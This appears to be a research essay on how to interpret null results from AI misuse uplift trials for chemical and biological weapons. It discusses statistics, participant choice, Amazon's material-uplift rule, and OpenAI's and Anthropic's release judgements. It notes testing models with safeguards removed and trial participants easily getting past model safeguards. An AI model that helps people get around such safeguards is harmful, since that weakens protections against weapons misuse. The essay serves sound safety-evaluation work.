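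A group with a tutor cannot reveal problems that affect only the AI group, such as refusals or unused access. Researchers need the logs to find those. They can also give the task to the AI system on its own, a condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for every uplift study. If the system scores 70 alone, while people score 33 with it and 30 without it, participants got little of the help it could have given. Whether they would learn to get more within a few months then matters more than the upper bound.

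Refusals are part of the product, so they belong in a trial of the product as released. They are a flaw in the trial only if the developer wants to know what happens when somebody gets around the safeguards.

Excluding people from the analysis because the logs show they did not use the AI system would break the randomisation, since people who ignore a useful tool may differ from those who use it. The usual alternative is to analyse everyone in their randomly assigned group. This is cautious in a trial designed to detect a difference, but the 2016 FDA guidance warns that it is not necessarily cautious in a trial designed to show there is none.

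If some people in the control group use AI, or some in the AI group don't, researchers can roughly correct the estimated uplift by dividing it by the difference between the groups' rates of AI use. This still compares the groups as randomised. If 50% of the AI group and 25% of the control group used AI, they would divide by 0.25, so an estimate of 3 points becomes 12. In the trial with 30 people per arm, the upper bound rises from 11.5 to 46, which is too high to be reassuring. The calculation assumes that access affects scores only through use, and it treats use as either yes or no, so the result is more useful as a warning than as a final estimate.

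Researchers can also choose a task on which earlier trials have reliably found uplift. Drug regulators ask for the same kind of history, but even drugs that work often lack it. The 2016 FDA guidance notes that only a small number of the more than 30 trials of beta blockers after a heart attack showed a significant benefit. Uplift research has far fewer repeated trials, though computer-based biology tasks like Zhang's are obvious choices.

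Good evidence from past trials can also go out of date. The same guidance gives the example of ACE inhibitors for heart failure. Trials showed their benefit before patients routinely took several newer drugs, so nobody can be sure that it still applies. If internet search now gives the control group AI-written answers, uplift on a task may be small today even if it was large two years ago and the model is now better.

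### A near-zero effect among experienced workers

A study of customer support found that an AI assistant clearly benefited one group of workers and gave almost no benefit to another. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced the assistant in stages. In the 2024 version of the paper, access raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and most skilled agents became slightly faster, but their work quality fell slightly.

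The gains among newer agents are a partial positive control. They show that the assistant could help with this job and that the company's records could capture the improvement, so a faulty assistant or an insensitive measure cannot explain the small effect among experienced agents. The effect may instead be small because experienced agents ignored the assistant's suggestions or were already close to the highest speed the job allows.

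The study was not randomised. It compared agents who had the assistant with agents who did not have it yet, and this comparison is fair only if the two groups' performance would otherwise have changed similarly. The estimates would be too high if managers gave the assistant first to teams that were about to improve anyway, and too low if those teams were about to get worse, even with a large sample.

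A "small" effect also needs an interval before anyone can compare it with a margin. The paper's abstract gives none for the experienced agents, so someone who has read only the abstract cannot tell whether the results rule out a 5% gain in their speed. Speed and quality also moved in opposite directions, so an outcome that combined them could show almost no change even though the assistant had altered how experienced people worked. In a misuse trial, a team worried mainly about speed would need a separate upper bound on the speed gain.

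## What a group's null result supports in a decision about misuse risk

Suppose a developer runs a careful trial with novices, using a margin of 10 points, and finds an upper bound on uplift of 8 points. The developer can then say that this model raised these people's scores on this task by less than 10 points. Whoever decides on the release must also judge whether the model adds serious risk once the public can use it. Answering that from the trial result takes several more steps, and each needs its own evidence.

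| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| From "not significant" to "small" | An upper bound below a margin set in advance |
| From the participants to likely attackers | Participants with similar skills, motivation and time |
| From the help participants got to the help available | Participants who use the model's full abilities |
| From the trial task to the real one | A task that contains the obstacle that stops attackers now |
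| From the tested model to the released one | A tested version at least as capable, with safeguards no stronger |

Most published null results fail at the first step, and a trial that passes it can still fail at a later one. For example, if real attackers would get twice as much out of the model as the participants did, the bound of 8 points becomes 16, and recruiting more participants of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

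A mismatch between the trial and a real attack can make a null result more reassuring. If participants had better tools than any attacker would, the trial probably overstates the uplift an attacker would get. The developer has to work out whether each mismatch raises or lowers the measured uplift.

### Participants who leave help unused

Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift among novices on computer-based tasks, but their data also show how much help people can leave unused. The 4.16 given earlier is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% without LLMs to just over 17% with them. From a 5% baseline, the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27%, so the data support an uplift of more than twofold.

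The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 0.49 and the novices 0.25. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. A null result from people who get less out of a model than it can do alone would be weak evidence about how much it could help a more skilled user.

People using a model can also score higher than the model does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with LLMs scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. A team that tests both should use the higher score to judge misuse risk.

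In Zhang's study, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the short questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer coding tasks. The participants were new to biology, but some had already worked on testing or prompting language models. That experience probably makes them a reasonable stand-in for a determined attacker, who would have time to practise.

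McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift trials. Several said that participants often use the AI system less than researchers expect, and most thought that a safety test should use people who have had training or already know such tools. Training only the AI group could also teach that group some biology, so training both groups is safer. Motivation also matters, because the attackers of most concern are persistent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying participants an hourly rate plus bonuses for reaching milestones, though bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat.

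### A task without the obstacle

LLM access helped on seven of Zhang's eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a long virology problem, novices scored 0.58 without LLMs and 0.53 with them. The researchers had given the participants, but not the LLMs, the published paper on which the problem was based, so a task that would normally start with a literature search became a test of reading. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

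If the trial had included only this task, it would have found no uplift from models that more than tripled accuracy overall. That null result may be accurate for people who already have the right paper, but it would mislead anyone worried about people who don't.

Hands-on laboratory skill is the obstacle people argue about most in misuse trials. Many developers ask participants to write a plan instead of doing laboratory work, because it is cheaper and safer. Many of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees found such tasks "highly dubious" as a proxy for a realistic attack. A null result on a written plan is reassuring if attackers need a good plan to succeed and AI helps them no more in the laboratory than it does with planning. A developer that relies on these assumptions should justify them, because a model that adds little to a written plan might still help someone work out why an experiment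 failed.

### Easier tests and the case of o1-preview

Developers sometimes have no trial of the group they are worried about and instead test only the model. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it concluded that the model could help experts plan an attack but could not give novices meaningful help. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, helping experts counted as "medium" risk and required no special measures. Helping novices counted as "high" risk and would have delayed the release until further safeguards were in place.

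OpenAI argued that making a weapon takes laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. It was still developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, so its evidence came from three multiple-choice tests. Righetti criticised this reasoning a month later on the blog Planned Obsolescence, arguing that such tests support OpenAI's conclusion only if passing them is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails them.

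| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 74.5% near-final, 81% final | About 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% near-final | No published figure |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning multi-step DNA experiments) | 39.4% near-final | 60% |

ProtocolQA is probably easier than helping a novice, but the final model did about as well on it as experts with internet access. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether 69% on the troubleshooting test was good or bad. The model did clearly worse than experts only on Cloning Scenarios. That test has 41 questions, so the 95% interval for the model's score runs from about 24% to 54%, which is still below the experts' 60%. But the test is meant to challenge professional biologists, who had specialised software that o1-preview lacked, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a beginner.

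Righetti also doubted that the model's score alone was a good guide to what a novice could do with it. In the OpenAI trial described earlier, GPT-4o greatly raised novices' scores on a long-form test, but a month later OpenAI reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0% on what appears to be the same test. Righetti acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring in between.

He concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview was high risk, and added "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either". He did not claim that the model could help novices. His conclusion seems right. The argument about laboratory skills was plausible, but the three weak tests behind it did not show that novices gain nothing. A small laboratory trial would not have settled the matter, since even the later Los Alamos pilot with o1 had only ten participants.

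Righetti's condition about easy tests applies only to models tested alone. In an uplift trial, an easy task can hide a benefit, as the previous section explained.

The result of a comparison with experts can also depend on which version of the model was tested. On ProtocolQA, the near-final model scored below the experts, but after a few weeks of further training, the final model scored above them.

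Uplift trials have this problem more than automated tests do, because they take longer and so have to start earlier. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its uplift trials in 2026 on an earlier snapshot of the model with the safeguards removed. It then compared the snapshots on automated tests and judged that the earlier one had comparable abilities. This check is sensible if better models still score higher on the automated tests. But Anthropic writes in the same document that the model "saturates" many of its most objective tests, which weakens the check.

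A model can also become more useful after its release without any new training. Righetti cites a Google team that gave GPT-4 Turbo specialised debugging tools several months after it came out and raised its score on a cyberattack test from about 5–25% to about 75–100%. A null result therefore goes out of date, and does so sooner for a model whose weights anyone can download and modify.

### From novices to experts and back

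A trial of novices cannot set an upper limit on experts' uplift without an assumption about the gap between the groups. If novices gain less than 8 points and experts gain at most 10 points more than novices, experts gain less than 18. The trial of novices does not provide the figure of 10, and as earlier sections showed, a trial that could measure it would need far more people than one that measures novices' uplift.

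Either experts or novices could plausibly benefit more from an LLM. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, most novices failed the core tasks with or without one. Someone who already has the manual skills might make much better use of the same advice and would notice errors in it sooner. In the customer support study in the previous section, however, new agents benefited more than experienced ones, so a trial with only experienced agents would have badly underestimated the benefit to new ones.

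Even if both groups gained equally, one group's null result would not automatically support the same conclusion about risk for the other, because the margins differ. In the earlier example of expected harm, the margin was twofold for novices and 1.4-fold for experts, so an upper bound of 1.7-fold would be acceptable for novices but too high for experts.

"Expert" also covers very different people. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, no biology PhD graduate produced a plan for a catastrophic scenario without critical shortcomings. But Anthropic also reports that experts consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios, and took this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have. A null result for people with doctorates would not have applied to those experts.

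If skilled testers remove a model's safeguards, try hard for weeks and get nothing correct about a task, the model is unlikely to help either novices or experts with it. A null result in one group is a poor substitute for this evidence of what the model can produce.

A review of uplift trials, posted on an online forum in May 2026, concludes from two laboratory trials without significant results that any uplift for novices is too small to be dangerous. The larger trial was compatible with a 2.62-fold increase, the smaller had ten participants, and the review does not say how much uplift would be dangerous. It then correctly acknowledges that both trials lacked power and may have understated the uplift, which removes the support for its conclusion.

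The same review concludes from OpenAI's 2024 study that experts gain more than students, because their average gains in accuracy and completeness were larger. Those averages came from groups of 25 using different versions of GPT-4, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The review may still be right that experts deserve more attention. Its author looked for laboratory trials of experts and found none, so there is no null laboratory result to interpret for that group.

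### Amazon's rule for material uplift

Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) reports the largest of these trials and sets out a formal rule for deciding whether a model provides "material uplift". In the trial, 527 people with a little relevant education wrote attack plans in one of four domains (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), but nobody carried out any part of a plan.

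Each domain had three groups of roughly 45 people. One group wrote a plan in a day with only a search engine. Another did the same with the model. The third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model in a second session. Technical and operational experts scored every stage of each plan without knowing which plans involved the model.

Amazon makes two comparisons. "Generative uplift" is the difference between plans written from scratch with and without the model, and "revisionist uplift" is the difference between a revised plan and its first draft. A metric, such as the accuracy of one stage, shows material uplift only if both comparisons are significant after a Bonferroni correction and both increases are at least 10% of the metric's scale. One such metric is enough for the domain to count as showing material uplift.

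Only the radiological domain met the rule. In the chemical domain, revising a plan with the model improved some operational scores, but not by enough to meet it. For the biological and nuclear domains, Amazon reports "no material uplift".

That phrase could mislead readers, because the rule cannot show that the uplift is below 10% of the scale. If the true effect on some metric is exactly 10%, the estimate will fall below 10% about half the time, however many people take part. The other requirements make the rule even more likely to miss an effect of that size.

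The next table gives estimates of how often one metric would meet the whole rule. They assume groups of 45, 47 and 45, as in the chemical domain; a standard deviation of 20% of the scale; a correlation of 0.5 between the same person's two plans; and a correction for 29 tests, one for each metric if experts scored five stages of each plan.

| True effect in both comparisons, as a share of the scale | Chance that the metric meets the rule |
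|---|---|
| 5% | Below 1% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 81% |
| 20% | 99% |

So if the true effect on a metric were exactly at Amazon's threshold, the measured effect would fail to meet that threshold four times in five. At least one metric is more likely to qualify if the model improves many of them. How much more likely depends on how correlated the scores are, and scores for the same plan are probably highly correlated.

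Some metrics could not have met the rule's threshold of a 10-percentage-point increase. Technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of successful delivery, so that average can't have risen by 10 points. If the plans written without the model had averaged 1%, the model would have made success seven times as likely, and the rule would still have counted the increase as immaterial. Other metrics could have met the threshold, but the estimated chance of success is arguably the most important.

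Requiring both comparisons is also hard to justify when looking for danger, because an attacker needs only one effective way to use the model. If the model greatly improves plans written from scratch but does nothing for existing drafts, attackers will use it to write plans from scratch. Such a split is a realistic possibility, since Amazon found that the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain.

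Amazon's defence is that a result that passes every requirement very probably reflects a real and substantial improvement and not noise. This is true, and such a rule suits a company that wants to be sure before it reports a problem. There are other points in its favour:

- Amazon fixed the criteria in advance, so it could not move the threshold after seeing the scores.
- The comparison between a revised plan and its first draft is weak on its own, because people might improve a plan in a second session without any model. Requiring the other comparison as well protects against that error.
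- The study was large enough to make an effect of 20% of the scale in both comparisons very unlikely to go unnoticed. Few other trials could claim as much.
- Amazon did not treat a "no" as the end of the matter. It also measured whether the model gave expert-level instruction, which it did in all four domains, and recommended further investigation in each.

After the radiological result, Amazon added safety training and better content filters and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds. The measures may well have worked, but the retest is another null result under the same rule. The original result was only slightly above the threshold, and if the true effect was at the threshold, an unchanged model would have fallen short of it on that metric in most retests of the same size.

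A rule based on upper bounds would put the burden of proof on anyone claiming safety. Amazon would say that uplift on a metric is below 10% of the scale only if the upper bound on that uplift is below 10%. Under the assumptions above, with a 5% error rate, the upper bound for plans written from scratch is 6 points above the estimate.

| Estimated uplift, as a share of the scale | Upper bound | Amazon's rule | Upper-bound rule |
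|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | No material uplift | Below the limit |
| 7% | 13% | No material uplift | Undecided |
| 12% | 18% | Material, if revised plans also pass | Not below the limit |

The two rules give different results for the middle row. Under Amazon's rule, an estimate of 7% gets the same label as an estimate of 3%, although the data are compatible with an effect well above the threshold. Under an upper-bound rule, the company would have to collect more data, add safeguards or openly accept the uncertainty. It would also need low upper bounds for both comparisons, since the dangerous effect could be in either one.

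This rule would leave many harmless models undecided. If the model has no effect on a metric, the metric's upper bound would fall below 10% in about 86% of such trials, and if the true effect is 3%, in about 61%. Requiring this of every metric would make a pass much rarer. Amazon could reduce the problem by choosing in advance two or three metrics that best represent the danger. It could also keep its current rule for declaring uplift and use the upper bound to declare its absence, with results in between counted as undecided.

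Amazon also limited its study to people with little training, for two reasons. The first is that trained participants' existing ability would inflate the measured uplift, which is wrong because a control group with the same training would have the same ability. The second is that most safety policies are concerned with whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. That is a fair reason to study novices first, but the results support no conclusion about people with more training.

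### Acting without a clear null result

Anthropic's early trials were far smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of seven AI companies, describes one on acquiring biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan. They used either basic internet resources alone or those resources and Claude, whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies, although OpenAI and Meta had reported trials of earlier models.

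In the trial of Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, below the 2.8-fold level that Anthropic considered acceptable. But with nine people per group, a control average of 25% and a standard deviation of only 10 percentage points, the upper bound on the uplift would be about 3.2-fold. The trial therefore could not show that the true uplift was below 2.8-fold.

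Anthropic did not treat the result as reassurance. According to its *System card* (2025), it could not rule out the level of uplift that called for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released Opus 4 with them. Decision-makers should handle an inconclusive trial this way when the precaution is not too burdensome, and doing so let Anthropic act without pretending that the trial had settled the question.

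Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview. It wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, its threshold for helping novices with known weapons, but it applied strong filters and access controls anyway. Once a company has decided to apply such safeguards, the exact uplift for novices matters less than whether the safeguards work, and a trial that removes them doesn't test that. Zhang's study gives some cause for concern, because 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards of the models available in 2025.

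The harder judgement concerns CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, where Anthropic still relies on a model's shortcomings. It judged that Mythos Preview had not reached it, citing weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. Part of the evidence was the trial in which no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings. In such a trial with 30 participants, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. A real team could also correct its mistakes.

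In a separate trial, participants were asked to write a protocol for recreating a known virus. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, they made 4.3 critical failures on average with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had preregistered a limit of 4.5 critical failures. If both trials counted failures in the same way, Mythos Preview crossed that limit. By then Anthropic had adopted a new policy that places less emphasis on whether a single test "rules in" or "rules out" a capability. The change has some merit, since one small trial should rarely decide the matter. But without fixed limits, outsiders have more difficulty telling which result would have changed the decision.

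Anthropic has since become less confident. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic is now claiming that a substantial uplift remains below the CB-2 threshold, which requires a more precise measurement than the older claim of no uplift.

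The evidence has not become more precise. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the next version, Mythos 5.1, probably does not cross CB-2, but notes that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. MCNAIR also suspects that one automated test gave the model too few resources, and estimates that the human participants in that test had 2 to 10 times as many. It found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had checked the judgement on chemical and biological risk before release, although outside groups had reviewed other risks.

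### Wording that fits the result

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by claiming no more than their result supports. In the table below, X stands for a number they should fill in.

| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Not significant, with no margin set in advance | "We could not tell whether novices benefited. The data are compatible with an uplift of up to X." |
| Upper bound below a margin set in advance | "On this task, this version of the model raised novices' scores by less than X." |
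| Significant, with the upper bound above the margin | "The model helped novices, and the uplift may exceed X." |
| Significant for experts but not for novices, with no significant interaction | "The model helped experts. We could not tell whether novices gained less." |
| The whole interval for the interaction lies within a margin | "The two groups' uplifts differed by less than X." |
| No successes with the model | "The true success rate on this task could be as high as X." |
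| Below a threshold like Amazon's | "The estimate did not meet our criteria for material uplift. The upper bound was X." |

None of these sentences is about risk. A developer that wants to add "and the model therefore poses little risk to the public" has to argue for each step in this section's first table. It might write that novices' uplift was below the margin, that trained users did no better, that experts consider the task easier than the real one but think it depends on the same skill, and that the released version scored no higher than the tested one. If one of those statements is missing, the conclusion should be narrower.

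The phrases "no meaningful uplift" and "no evidence of uplift" are best avoided unless the same sentence states the margin. The second phrase is true of any trial too small to detect uplift.

### What a report has to disclose

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria. They cover automated tests of a model's knowledge, and an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift trials. Applied to a null result, the main requirements are these:

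- **Participants.** How the researchers defined "novice" or "expert", how they recruited people, and what experience participants had in the subject and with AI.
- **Task.** Why the researchers chose it, whether specialists helped to design it, and how it differs from the real one.
- **Use of the model.** What training and tools participants had, and whether safeguards were active.
- **Version.** Which version the researchers tested and how its abilities compare with those of the released one.
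- **Compliance.** How the researchers kept the control group away from AI, and any breaches they found.
- **Interpretation.** Which results would have led to a higher risk rating, whether the developer registered them in advance, how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.
- **Outlook.** How far the model might improve within three to six months, or one to two years if its weights will be public.

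A report that makes claims about groups should also give the number of people in each cell, the estimate and interval for each group and for the interaction, the margin and how it was derived, and every other subgroup the researchers examined. Without the cell sizes and intervals, a reader cannot tell whether novices gained little or the study tested too few of them to detect a gain.

The requirement to say what would have changed the conclusion is probably most useful for null results, because a developer that cannot name such a result has not really tested anything. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a developer would raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions held, one of them an uplift for novices of 30 percentage points or more. Anyone who adopts this format should look closely at the numbers, because under that rule an uplift of 60 points would not raise the rating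 if only one other condition held, and a small trial could easily estimate an uplift of 20 points when the true uplift was 30.

Some details, such as the exact task or participants' mistakes, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. They also stress that the standard covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could disclose everything on the list and still have run a trial that could not have detected the uplift it was meant to measure, but readers could at least see that.
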